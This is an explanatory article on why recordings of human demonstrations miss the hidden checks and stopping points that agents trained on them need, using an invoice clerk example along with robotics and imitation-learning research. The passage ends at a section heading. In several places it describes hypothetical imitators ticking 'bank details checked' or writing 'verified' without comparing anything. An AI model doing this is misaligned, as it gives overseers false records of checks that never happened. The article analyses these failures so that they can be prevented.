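# Recovering the checks and stopping points that recorded human demonstrations leave out

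## Demonstrations, checks and stopping points

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks on a computer with little help from a person. It can open applications, fill in forms and send messages. Someone who wants an agent to take over a routine task can write instructions for it, or do the task while software records the screen and let the agent learn from the recording. Recording is appealing because many office procedures are not written down and the people who follow them are busy.

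A demonstration is a person's recorded performance of a task, from which an agent is meant to learn. The trace is what the recorder stores: screenshots, clicks, keystrokes or logged events, in time order. Business software often keeps its own trace as an event log, a table in which each row gives the case number, activity name and time of one business event. The imitator is the agent or model that learns from demonstrations. It has access only to the trace, which leaves out some of what the person did, such as reading and comparing information or remembering a phone call from last week.

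### A clerk and a thousand invoices

Suppose a clerk receives 1,000 supplier invoices. For each one, she compares the bank account on the invoice with the account in the supplier file, by eye and without clicking anything. In 980 cases the numbers agree and she pays. In the other 20 they differ. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have sent an invoice in the supplier's name. She can't tell which from the page, so she leaves the invoice unpaid and goes on to the next. The trace of her work shows 980 near-identical payments.

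Before each payment she does a check, which means she compares the state of things with what it should be. Checks can also come after an action, as when someone reopens a file to see whether it saved. Hers is a hidden check, because she carries it out but the trace does not show it. The moment before she releases the money is a stopping point, a place in the procedure where she would halt, hand over or abandon the task if the check failed. The stop rule is the condition that triggers the halt, in her case that the two account numbers differ.

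These terms are worth keeping apart because an agent can learn one without the others. It might open the supplier file, read both numbers, and pay anyway. It has then copied the visible steps of the check but has no stop rule. Or it might stop in the right place under the wrong rule, such as stopping whenever the supplier is new.

Each of the 980 payments is a golden-path recording, which is a recording of a run where nothing goes wrong. In these runs, the check doesn't change what the clerk does next, and someone timing her work might conclude that she was a little slow. The check is useful only for the 20 invoices that have no payment in the trace.

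### From trace to behaviour

There are two main routes from a trace to an agent that does the task. One changes the model itself. Behavioural cloning trains a model to predict the demonstrator's next action from what the model can observe at that moment. The trace supplies pairs of an observation $o_t$ (the screen at step $t$, for instance) and the action $a_t$ that the person then took. The model, or policy, assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ to every possible action, and training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make this sum as small as possible:

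$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

Each term shrinks as the model gives more probability to what the person did. The formula doesn't include the person's reasons. Every recorded invoice in the clerk's trace ends in a payment, so a model that pays with probability 1 has zero loss on that step. On the full thousand invoices, this model will match the clerk on 980, or 98%, but it will also pay the 20 that the clerk didn't.

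The other route produces a text and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A language model uses the trace to draft a skill, and the agent then follows it. A skill is a written, reusable procedure that an agent loads before doing a task. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*, a guide for users of its model Claude, describes a skill as a folder containing a text file that opens with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 200. Claude sees these first and uses the description to decide whether the skill applies. If it does, Claude reads the instructions in the body and may open reference files that the body points to. A stop rule in the body therefore has no effect if the agent doesn't load the skill, and a stop rule in a reference file also requires the agent to open that file.

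Vaughan (2026), in *Record and Replay*, a blog post on the OpenAI feature of that name, traces "programming by demonstration" back to the mid-1980s and to two later books, *Watch What I Do* by Allen Cypher, from 1993, and *Your Wish Is My Command* by Henry Lieberman, from 2001. The macro recorders of that tradition replayed clicks literally and broke when a dialogue box moved by a few pixels. A skill describes the logic of the task instead of the coordinates, so the agent can cope with a moved box. This is a real advance in reproducing the steps, but a skill can include the clerk's comparison only if the person or agent writing it has evidence that the comparison took place.

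### Two recorders and their makers' advice

Vaughan reports that OpenAI released Record & Replay on 18 June 2026 as part of the desktop app for Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's guide, *Record & Replay*, the user starts a recording, performs the workflow on a Mac and stops the recording. Codex captures the user's actions and the content of the windows during the recording, then drafts a skill. The skill covers when to use the workflow, the inputs, the steps in order and, in the guide's words, "how to verify the result". To replay the workflow, the user opens a new conversation and supplies whatever has changed, such as the file or the date range. The guide's examples are modest: filing an expense, booking a parking space and downloading a recurring report.

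Instructions on "how to verify the result" will be enough for some tasks, but they may not catch a bad invoice. A draft made from the clerk's recording might tell the agent to open the invoice, enter the amount and the account number, release the payment, and confirm that the status now reads "paid". That last step is a sensible check, but all 20 bad invoices would pass it. It comes after the money has gone, and it tests whether the agent did what it set out to do, while the clerk's doubt was about whether to pay at all. The guide does not list a stop rule as part of a skill.

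A capable model might well add the comparison without prompting, since its training data will have covered invoice fraud, and that would help this clerk. But the addition would be a guess based on general knowledge of how careful people pay invoices, and such a guess would not recover a check that only her office makes.

OpenAI seems aware of the gap. It advises users to refine the skill after recording "to call out hidden preferences that matter", and gives naming conventions, field defaults and decision points as examples. The clerk's check is a decision point. If she thinks of it, she can add a short instruction to compare the account number with the supplier file before paying and to leave the invoice unpaid if they differ. But the tip leaves her to notice that the check is missing, which is harder than writing it down.

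Some of the other tips encourage people to record a case where nothing goes wrong. OpenAI asks for a "short and complete" demonstration of a workflow whose steps are stable. Few people would choose a disputed invoice for that. Even if the clerk picked an invoice at random, the chance of recording a mismatch would be 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

Anthropic's counterpart, Record a skill, appeared a month later. Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026) reported on 21 July that the feature was reaching subscribers, and gave organising invoices in a spreadsheet as an example of what a user might show it. Anthropic's *Release notes* list an earlier attempt, a "Record a workflow" function for its browser extension, in December 2025, alongside an open standard meant to let skills work across different companies' AI products. If the standard works as intended, a skill that lacks a check can be moved to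 another product with the check still missing.

With Record a skill, the user sends Claude a video of the screen together with clicks, typing and voice, and Claude proposes a skill for the user to read before saving it. A recording can last about ten minutes, long enough for the clerk to process ten invoices at a minute each. The chance that at least one of them had a mismatched account would be about 18% ($1 - 0.98^{10}$). Afterwards the system keeps screenshots and discards the video and audio, so a later reviewer who wants to know why a step is present or missing has only the screenshots and the finished text.

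Anthropic tells users to talk while they work, because the recorded audio can supply what the screen does not show, such as the reason for leaving out a step or for picking one option over another. This is better timed than OpenAI's tip, because the clerk can mention that she is comparing the numbers while she does it, instead of having to remember it later. It still relies on her saying so. Much of a practised worker's skill is tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot readily put into words, and experts are often poor at describing their own checks. One user who replied to *Introducing Record & Replay*, OpenAI's announcement on its forum, said that people's narration often just names the clicks as they make them. A comment such as "I'm opening the invoice, now I'm clicking Pay" adds nothing to a trace that already has the click. This is one person's remark, and neither company's guide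 gives any figures on how often narration reveals a check.

Anthropic's guide also advises users to test a skill before relying on it. Most of that advice is about whether Claude loads the skill for the right requests. A user could follow all of it without testing a case where the agent should stop.

### Recording a whole workforce

Both products are designed for a person who has chosen to record and knows she is teaching. Meta tried collecting traces from people doing their ordinary work. Roytburg's April 2026 Fortune article, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026), drew on Reuters reporting to describe software that the company was installing on its US employees' computers. The software would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a list of work applications and websites. In the memo announcing it, Meta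 told staff that they could help just by doing their daily work. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune that "our models need real examples of how people actually use them", meaning computers. Roytburg also mentions a January report that OpenAI was asking contractors for real presentations and spreadsheets from their previous jobs. A finished spreadsheet contains even less evidence of what its author checked than a screen recording does.

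Meta's stated aim was to make its models better at low-level tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and a record of clicks is the right material for that. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had a larger aim. According to the Reuters report in Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), Bosworth wrote to staff that agents would eventually do most of the work under human direction and review, and that they should "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene". This comes close to asking for stopping points. An intervention leaves a trace because the person takes over and does something, but the look that prompted it may not. Looks that find nothing wrong are far more common, and they leave no trace either. Bosworth did not explain how Meta would train the agents.

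Meta named the programme the Model Capability Initiative, and Bosworth told employees that they could not opt out on their work laptops. In June, after more than 1,500 of them had signed a petition, a new memo allowed them to pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and to request full exemptions, as The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reported. By then, internal documents showed the tool collecting data across more than 200 applications and websites. Letting employees pause for sensitive tasks protects their privacy, but the gaps in the recordings would then tend to fall where people handle passwords, personal records and bank details, which are probably among the places where they check most carefully.

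The pause button was in use only briefly, because Meta soon stopped the whole programme. It did so on 22 June, after discovering that anyone in the company could read sensitive data from the tool, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). The programme was still on hold in mid-September. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta called it suspended rather than cancelled and indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. Meta has not said whether it ever trained a model on the data. The case shows that a large employer wanted such traces and was able to collect them, but it offers no evidence about what an imitator would learn from them.

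### Two questions

Now that ordinary users have recorders like these, the clerk's case raises two practical questions. The first is how to recover a hidden check from the trace or from the person who recorded it. The second is how to know that an agent has learned the check.

The second is harder than it looks, because agreement with the clerk is a poor guide. The agent that pays every invoice agrees with her 98% of the time. So does an agent that leaves all 20 mismatched invoices unpaid but also makes 20 false stops, meaning that it holds back 20 invoices with nothing wrong. The first agent would send money to a fraudster, while the second would annoy some suppliers by delaying their payments. A tester therefore has to count the two kinds of error separately, and needs enough bad invoices to do so. Real ones are rare, so this usually requires planted faults, which are defects that the tester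 deliberately puts into test cases and that a particular check should catch, such as an invoice with only two digits of the account number changed.

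## How checks and stops disappear from the data

The clerk's comparison can be lost at several points before it reaches an imitator's training data. This can happen while she works, because the recorder has nothing to store, or weeks later, when someone cleans up the recordings. The timing affects whether the check can be recovered, because a pause that a filter deleted may still be in the original video, but a phone call outside the recording is not.

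### Looks and memories

When a clerk checks the account number on an invoice by glancing at the supplier file, the recorder has no event to store. If she knows the number by heart and never opens the file, the screen doesn't show the comparison either.

*Work2Skill* (2026) describes a system that records computer work and drafts skills from it. The recorder stores video of a chosen region of the screen, along with mouse and keyboard events. It also saves still images at moments such as a click, the end of a scroll, a keyboard shortcut or a change of window, but not when the user only looks at something. For one of the clerk's payments, the stills would show the screen around her click on "Pay". The video would also cover the seconds before the click, and both account numbers might be legible, but nothing in the data would show that she was reading them. The user can mark an extra frame by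 hand, which would help if she thought to do it.

### The branch not taken

When an invoice is good, the recording shows only the branch of the clerk's procedure that ends in payment. A careless colleague who pays every invoice without looking would leave the same clicks, apart from timing, so each recording is equally probable under either procedure. The likelihood ratio, which measures how far the evidence favours one procedure over the other, is 1 for each good invoice and still 1 after 980 of them ($1^{980} = 1$), and more good invoices would not change it. A single recorded mismatch would distinguish the two procedures, because the colleague would pay the invoice and the clerk would not.

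### Phones, paper and other screens

The recorder doesn't capture some checks. The clerk may check a printed list of approved suppliers on her desk, or a second monitor outside the recorded region.

Suppose she calls the supplier about one of the 20 mismatched invoices, using the phone number in her own file, and the supplier confirms that it has changed banks. She updates the account number and pays. The trace contains a mismatch, five minutes with no recorded activity, an edit to the supplier file and a payment. Because the call is missing, an imitator could wrongly learn to resolve a mismatch by replacing the account number on file with the one on the invoice, which is what a fraudster would want.

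### Cases that nobody keeps

The other mismatched invoices stay unpaid. Even if the clerk recorded some of them, whoever prepared the data might remove them as unfinished work.

*Work2Skill* includes the screening rule for its dataset, WorkDemo-350. The dataset contains 350 demonstrations, and 286 of them show tasks from a corrected version of OSWorld, a benchmark that tests agents on real desktop software. The researchers first excluded the OSWorld tasks that cannot be completed. They then reviewed the recordings and discarded any that were incomplete, left out key operations or ended in the wrong state.

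The rule suits the dataset's purpose, because a skill drafted from a botched run could repeat the mistake. But OSWorld deliberately includes impossible tasks, for which the right answer is to stop. In the original benchmark, introduced in *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 30 of the 369 tasks (8.1%) are infeasible, and an agent gets credit on these only if it declares that the task can't be done. *AnyAct* (2026) reuses 198 of the tasks, including 21 infeasible ones, on which the agent scores one if its final action is FAIL and zero otherwise.

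Like WorkDemo-350, *OS-MAP* (2025) left such tasks out. Its stated reasons were that their descriptions were ambiguous or that their solutions were indirect, open-ended and hard to score. One task asked the agent to convert a PowerPoint presentation to video and play it in the media player VLC. The objection is fair for some of the tasks, but a person can still demonstrate a stop by searching for a missing feature, failing to find it and saying so. A format for recording this already exists. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) published a large collection of desktop demonstrations whose list of actions includes ending a task with "failure". They also accept demonstrations that contain mistakes, arguing that a model needs examples of mistakes to learn to notice and correct its own.

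Under a rule like WorkDemo-350's, the wording of the task would determine whether recordings of the clerk leaving an invoice unpaid stay in the data. If the instruction was "pay this invoice", the reviewer counts the recording as a failure and discards it, but if it was "deal with this invoice correctly", the same recording is a success.

Robotics researchers also commonly filter for success. *OpenVLA* (2024) reports removing 307 of the 2,000 demonstrations in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, because they failed when replayed. *La-JEPA* (2026) kept 1,777 of 2,000 under a similar rule. *DreamVLA* (2026) accepts only successful episodes from its simulated expert, and acknowledges that this improves their quality but changes their distribution. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026) warns users that every episode in its dataset succeeds, so models can't learn from failure or recovery. The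 rejected robot episodes were probably mostly fumbles, with few if any decisions to stop. The counts show that the filter is routine, but we can't infer from them how many stops it removes from office recordings.

### Cleaning away the pauses

People pause while they work, and roboticists often delete the pauses before training, even from successful recordings. *OpenVLA* defines a "no-op" as an action in which the robot's arm barely moves or turns and its gripper doesn't change state. The researchers removed all of these because otherwise the model learned to imitate them and froze indefinitely at certain points.

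The freezing follows from behavioural cloning. Suppose a person holds still for 2.8 seconds and then moves, while a camera records 30 frames a second. The training data contain 84 nearly identical pictures labelled "stay" and one labelled "move", so the model learns that staying is by far the most likely action. The model stays, the picture doesn't change, and the model predicts "stay" again. The person moved because she had finished looking or thinking, which the picture does not show.

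In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), Cowling trained several kinds of model to make a robot arm put a green ball in a basket. The training recordings began with a median of 2.8 seconds of stillness. One kind of model, Diffusion Policy, failed to start moving in 106 of 110 attempts. When Cowling trained it on recordings with the idle openings cut, it failed to start in 15 of 150 attempts, and its successes rose from 3 in 110 to 49 in 150. The two sets of tests took place on different days, but a model trained on the uncut recordings and tested alongside the new ones still failed to start in 9 of 10 attempts. Two other kinds of model trained on the same uncut recordings started every time, so pauses don't always cause freezing.

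Filtering helps in video games too, though researchers disagree about which pauses to remove. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) trained a model on recordings of people playing Minecraft. In 35% of the recorded actions, players touched neither keyboard nor mouse, sometimes because they were waiting for something in the game to finish. The cloned model was often idle more than 95% of the time. Removing these null actions made it better at crafting objects, and the best version removed only runs of three or more. *CrafterDojo* (2025), which used a similar game, removed short runs but kept those of 20 steps or more, except during sleep, because a long wait can be deliberate, as when a player shelters from arrows behind a stone. The score was 97.68, compared with 95.48 without any filtering, but this comparison doesn't show whether keeping the long waits helped.

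Removing pauses can also do harm. In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) observed that pauses in expert recordings of simulated two-armed robot tasks tended to come just before difficult movements, such as grasping an object. They filtered out the smallest movements and had the robot carry out longer sequences of actions before predicting again. The share of failures that involved idling fell from 84.9% to 3.5%, but overall performance often got worse, even after extensive tuning. Their explanation is that small movements often coincide with the parts of a task that need precision. Lining up a gripper differs from checking account numbers, but if careful people also tend to slow down before a step they can't undo, filtering out idle time would delete evidence close to the stopping points.

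Such filters remain common. *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) removes unsuccessful episodes and idle frames from LIBERO, and *Physical Words* (2026) discards whole recordings if the motion freezes or too many steps are stationary.

Office recordings are also cleaned. A typical task can produce thousands of mouse and keyboard signals, too many for efficient training, so Wang and colleagues kept only the start and end of each mouse movement. *CUA-Suite* (2026) treats cursor movement as preparation for a click and leaves it out of the action history given to models. If the clerk runs her cursor along the digits as she compares them, either step could remove the only visible sign of her check. Wang and colleagues also had a language model review each recorded step, and did not train on those it marked as incorrect or redundant. Opening the supplier file and closing it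 without changing anything could easily look redundant.

Skill writing can have the same effect. The instructions in *Work2Skill* tell the language model to remove "retries or idle actions that do not teach recovery", and a longer prompt that the researchers tested for comparison adds exploratory scrolling to the list. That includes a clerk scrolling down to read the bank details and then back up. The instructions also ask the model to keep stop conditions, but the model can keep a condition only if it has evidence of it.

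### What a missing check can mean

The finished trace will show payments with no sign of a check before them. The clerk may have compared the numbers by eye, skipped the comparison because she was in a hurry, or not needed it, for instance because the accounting software had filled in the account number from the supplier file. The clicks could be the same in all three cases, but an imitator should learn something different from each. It should copy the check in the first case and restore it in the second. In the third it can leave the check out, but only for invoices that the software has filled in.

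Skipped checks cause the most trouble because they put bad examples among the good ones. If the clerk skips one comparison in ten, she will pay about two of the 20 mismatched invoices. Those payments look like all the others, and behavioural cloning trains a model to reproduce them.

### Landing from an unstable approach

Some aviation records remove part of this ambiguity. Airlines require an aircraft to meet criteria for a stable approach, such as limits on speed and rate of descent, by a certain height. If it doesn't, the crew should go around, which means breaking off the landing, climbing away and usually trying again. This stop rule has a fixed stopping point, and flight data can show whether the approach was stable and what the crew did next.

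Flight crews rarely abandon an unstable approach. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, their final report to the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) write that 3.5 to 4% of approaches are unstable and that 95 to 97% of crews flying them continue to land. Their rates come from earlier industry analyses, including a review of 2011, so current practice may differ. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) gives rounded figures: about 4% of approaches are unstable, and about 3% of those end in a go-around. At those rates, 100,000 approaches would include 4,000 unstable ones, of which 120 would end in a go-around and 3,880 in a landing.

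An imitator that copied those crews exactly would land from 97% of unstable approaches. If it always took the most likely action, it would never go around, yet it would still match the crews' decisions on 99.88% of approaches, leaving aside go-arounds for other reasons. Better sensors would not fix this, because the imitator would copy a failure to stop even if the recordings were complete.

Not every one of those landings was a mistake. Blajev and Curtis accept that the foundation's existing guidance may encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk. Drawing on a survey of 2,340 pilots, they concluded that pilots do not see the criteria as realistic. Going around also has dangers, and crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits, in one go-around in ten. However, according to a foundation study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which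 aircraft leave the runway, a go-around would have prevented 83% of them.

Flight data can show that a crew broke the rule, but not whether they judged the risk well or were just lucky. Blajev and Curtis proposed testing new criteria and recommended compliance targets for airlines and automatic cockpit alerts, rather than accepting common practice as the standard. Anyone training a system to imitate people from such records faces the same choice between the written rule and what people do, and collecting more recordings of ordinary practice won't resolve it.

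### Evidence that could fill the gaps

The remedies differ because the information goes missing in different places.

| Loss | In the invoice example | Evidence that could repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking and remembering | The clerk compares two numbers without clicking | Eye tracking, full cursor paths, spoken comments during the work, interviews |
| A branch not taken | Good invoices show only payments | Recordings of mismatches, either real ones or planted faults |
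| Checks outside the capture | She phones the supplier | Call logs, paper notes, data from other systems, interviews |
| Abandoned cases | Nobody keeps the unpaid invoices | Unfinished recordings with the reason for stopping, open cases in an event log |
| Cleaning | A filter deletes her pause or her scrolling | The original recording, or filters that label idle moments instead of deleting them |
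| Ambiguous silence | A payment has no visible check before it | A separate record of whether the numbers matched, the written policy, the clerk's own explanation |

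## What imitation can and cannot learn about a hidden check

Even if the screen video is complete and nobody has deleted a pause, an imitator could still fail to learn the clerk's comparison. To learn it from the data alone, the imitator needs some invoices on which the account numbers differ, and its inputs must include the information she used to see that they differed.

### Two policies with the same likelihood

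Let $m=1$ if the account number on an invoice matches the supplier file, and $m=0$ if it doesn't. The clerk's policy $\pi_C$ pays only when $m=1$, while the policy $\pi_A$ of a careless colleague always pays. Golden-path recordings are equally probable under both, so for a set $D$ of them Bayes' rule leaves the odds between the two policies where they started:

$$\frac{P(\pi_C\mid D)}{P(\pi_A\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid \pi_C)}{P(D\mid \pi_A)}\cdot\frac{P(\pi_C)}{P(\pi_A)}=\frac{P(\pi_C)}{P(\pi_A)}$$

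If the imitator ends up with the clerk's policy, the preference for that policy came from something other than the demonstrations, such as a language model's general knowledge of invoice fraud.

Good invoices do carry some information, because they can refute stop rules that are too strict. If the clerk pays an invoice from a new supplier, she can't be following the rule "stop whenever the supplier is new". But they can't refute a rule for being too lax, and always paying is the laxest policy of all. (Constraint inference tries to get further by treating the shortcuts that an expert avoided as evidence that something forbade them.)

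Unfiltered recordings will eventually include a mismatch, but it may take many of them. If 2% of invoices are bad and they arrive independently, a set of 50 has no bad ones with probability $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. For a 95% chance of at least one, the team needs 149 invoices. If only one invoice in 1,000 is bad, it needs 2,995.

One recorded mismatch is enough to rule out $\pi_A$ if both account numbers are in the data, but it isn't enough to identify the clerk's rule. If that invoice was also the month's largest, for example, "stop above 9,000 euros" would fit the data just as well. Each additional recorded stop rules out some of these accidental explanations.

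### Stops without their cue

Now suppose that the trace includes all 20 stops but not the reason for them. The clerk knows the account numbers by heart, so the supplier file never appears on the screen. Nothing in the imitator's inputs distinguishes a bad invoice from a good one, so the model minimises its behavioural cloning loss by giving every invoice a 2% chance of a stop.

An imitator that acts on those probabilities will stop about 20 times in 1,000 invoices, as often as the clerk does, but at random. On average it catches $20 \times 0.02 = 0.4$ of the bad invoices and makes $980 \times 0.02 = 19.6$ false stops. The chance that it pays all 20 bad invoices is 67% ($0.98^{20}$). A manager who compared only the stop rates would find nothing wrong. If the imitator instead takes the most likely action each time, it never stops, and its agreement with the clerk rises from 96% to 98%. More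 recordings would make the 2% estimate more precise but would not help the imitator catch more fraud.

### When imitation can succeed

Statisticians call the missing cue an unobserved confounder, a variable that affects both the action and its outcome but is absent from the data. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out when imitation can succeed despite one. In their example, highway drivers react to the tail light of the car in front, but the drone filming them records only positions and speeds.

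In a simplified version, every variable is 0 or 1. The driver uses both the light and the traffic situation and always chooses correctly, for an average score of 1. Given the traffic situation alone, the driver's action is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A clone that reproduces those probabilities perfectly therefore chooses at random and scores 0.5 on average.

The test that Zhang and colleagues derived uses a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Take the diagram and delete the arrows that leave the action $X$. Any association that remains between $X$ and the outcome $Y$ can't be an effect of the action. Then look for a set of variables $Z$, all available to the imitator when it acts, that accounts for this association completely:

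$$Y \perp X \mid Z \quad \text{in the diagram without the arrows leaving } X$$

If such a set exists, cloning the expert's behaviour given exactly those variables, $\pi(x\mid z)=P(x\mid z)$, reproduces the expert's results. If no such set exists, no method can guarantee the same results from the diagram and the data in general, although in some cases the particular probabilities in the data still make it possible.

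For the clerk, the match $m$ affects both her decision and whether the money reaches the right company. Deleting the arrow from payment to outcome leaves the path $X \leftarrow m \rightarrow Y$. If the imitator receives both account numbers, they account for the association and cloning can work. Otherwise the path stays open. The theorem takes the full distribution of the expert's behaviour as given, so it doesn't cover data from which someone has removed the stops.

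Giving the imitator every available variable can make it less accurate. In another version of the highway example, Zhang and colleagues added the braking of a car in the left lane. The weather, which the data didn't include, influenced both that braking and the outcome. A clone that used all the inputs produced outcomes at a distance of 0.2937 from the driver's, where 0 means identical distributions. Leaving out the left-hand car reduced the distance to 0.0018.

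Most office tasks involve several actions in a row. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) extends the test to such sequences. In one of its examples, a driver reacts to car horns, but the training data have no sound. If the cameras show the cars in front, behind and to the side, and the positions of those cars determine whether anyone honks, the model can infer the horn from the images and match the driver. Without the side camera, its best possible score drops from 1 to 0.5. The example suggests a practical repair for the case of the clerk who remembers account numbers. The imitator can't access her memory, but an engineer can attach the supplier's record to each invoice, which gives the imitator what it needs to make the comparison.

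The agent must have the information before it acts. A bank's fraud notice that arrives three weeks after the payment may be in the log, but the agent can't use it to decide whether to pay. The sequential test works backwards from the last action, because a good later action can make an earlier mistake harmless. If the agent puts a bad invoice in the payment queue, it does no harm as long as it compares the numbers before releasing the queue.

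Kumor and colleagues tried this on four diagrams, drawing 10,000 random models for each. When a later action could repair an earlier one, choosing inputs by their test gave an average error of 0.04%, compared with 0.26% or 0.27% for the usual methods. When imitation was impossible, the usual methods still produced a policy, without warning that imitation was impossible, and the average error was 0.19%. These figures are averages over random models, but in unlucky cases, such as the missing side camera, the loss is half the score.

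Both tests require somebody to draw the diagram first. An engineer who knows about the comparison can then use them to check whether a trace is enough to learn it from. Otherwise, the engineer will leave the comparison out of the diagram, and a trace that lacks it may still pass.

### Learning from the wrong signal

A model may base its actions on something other than the real cue, even when that cue is among its inputs, if the other thing predicts the actions equally well in the recordings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on pictures that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the driver's actions well because the light and the braking go together in every recording, but it drives badly on the road because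 the light comes on only after someone has braked.

The invoice software might have a box labelled "bank details checked", which the clerk ticks after comparing the numbers. Each recorded payment then follows a tick. An imitator could learn to tick the box and pay without comparing the numbers, and the audit trail would falsely show that the comparison took place.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the model's inputs. In the games, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the picture. All the models predicted held-out demonstrations with almost no error, but those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the model with the extra input predicted the demonstrator's actions better but played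 worse than the model without it.

In driving experiments in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a model with access to the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one without, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other model did, needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). A low error on held-out recordings therefore does not show that a model has learned the right cue, because those recordings come from the same careful person and the misleading signal is just as reliable in them.

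### Repeating the last action

An imitation model is especially likely to rely on the previous action, because people tend to go on doing what they are doing. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. For example, when a driver waits at a red light and drives off on green, a model that repeats the driver's previous action predicts every step correctly except the one where the light changes, but if the same model controlled the car, it would never move off.

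Wen and colleagues tested whether cloned models behave this way by training them on six simulated robot tasks, giving each model the current and previous observations. They measured how well a small network could predict the next action from the last nine. The clones' actions were more predictable than the expert's on all six tasks. On the Humanoid task, the prediction error was 0.018 for the clone and 0.693 for the expert. The more predictable a clone was relative to the expert, the lower its reward tended to be, and some clones trained to imitate a running robot never took a step.

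This shortcut fails at stopping points. If the clerk's 20 stops are scattered through 1,000 invoices, a model that copies her previous decision is wrong about 40 times, once at each stop and once just after it. It agrees with her on 96% of the invoices but misses every stop. When the model works alone, it copies its own previous decision instead of hers, so once it pays the first invoice, it pays all the rest.

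### Taking an action as proof of the check

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a further error in what a model infers after it has acted. In the paper's example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert has been told which box contains the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on the expert's choices and their results, but without the tip, learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

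When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts the result as if the expert had chosen that box. In the training data an opened box always contained the prize, so the model predicts the prize with probability 1, although the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. The correct calculation treats the model's choice as an intervention, written $do(a)$, which carries no information about where the prize was.

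For the clerk's invoices, the two calculations are:

$$P(m=1\mid \text{pay})=\frac{1\times 0.98}{1\times 0.98+0\times 0.02}=1$$

$$P(m=1\mid do(\text{pay}))=P(m=1)=0.98$$

The clerk pays only after the numbers match, so her payment is proof of a match. An imitator that hasn't compared the numbers has no basis for inferring a match from its own payment, and 2% of its payments will go to the wrong account. If it makes that inference anyway, it will proceed as though the invoice had been checked. It may write "bank details verified" in the file, or skip a second review that could have caught the mistake.

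Language models can go wrong in a similar way with text. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. That guess becomes part of the text the model continues. People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model may continue as if Maxwell wrote the paper.

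More recordings don't fix this. When the imitator's action differs from the recorded one, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the imitator's action is no substitute, because the person in it may have chosen that action for a reason that doesn't apply here. Ortega and colleagues point out that this remains true even if the dataset contains every possible sequence of events. But the error shrinks as the observations reveal more of the hidden fact. If the imitator reads both account numbers and uses them, its own payment gives it no further evidence about whether they match.

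### When history gives the answer away

Sometimes the imitator can work out a hidden fact from what has happened so far. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies hidden facts that stay the same for a whole episode. In its simplest test, the expert knows which of five levers is correct and the imitator doesn't. The imitator gets feedback after each pull, and although that feedback is sometimes wrong, it could narrow down the answer by trying the levers.

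Behavioural cloning succeeded in some versions of this test and failed in others, and a small change in the noise could tip it from one to the other. Where it failed, the learner chose a lever at random and kept pulling it. It was right one time in five, even after 2,000 rounds of feedback. The cause is self-delusion again. With $c$ for the correct lever, $a_i$ for the pulls and $s_i$ for what the learner observes, the cloned learner in effect computes

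$$P(c\mid \text{history})\propto P(c)\prod_i \pi^E(a_i\mid c, s_i)\,P(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,c)$$

The factor $\pi^E$ is the probability that the expert would have made that pull. Including it is correct when the expert is pulling, but when the learner is pulling, it makes every pull count as evidence that the lever was the correct one, which can outweigh the feedback. Learners that trained on the results of their own behaviour dropped the factor and matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

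Swamy and colleagues proved that such learners can match the expert's average performance in the long run if the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and the learner can recover from its early mistakes. In a simulated running task with a hidden target speed, giving a cloned model the last five time steps made it perform worse, while a model that also learned from its own attempts did not decline sharply.

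Some office rules meet both conditions. Suppose the clerk works for several clients, each with its own approval limit, and the software rejects any payment above the limit. After one or two rejections, an agent can tell which limit applies and keep to it for the rest of the day. The bank account check meets neither condition. Knowing whether one invoice has the right account number doesn't help the agent judge the next, and a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to reverse.

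### Asking the expert

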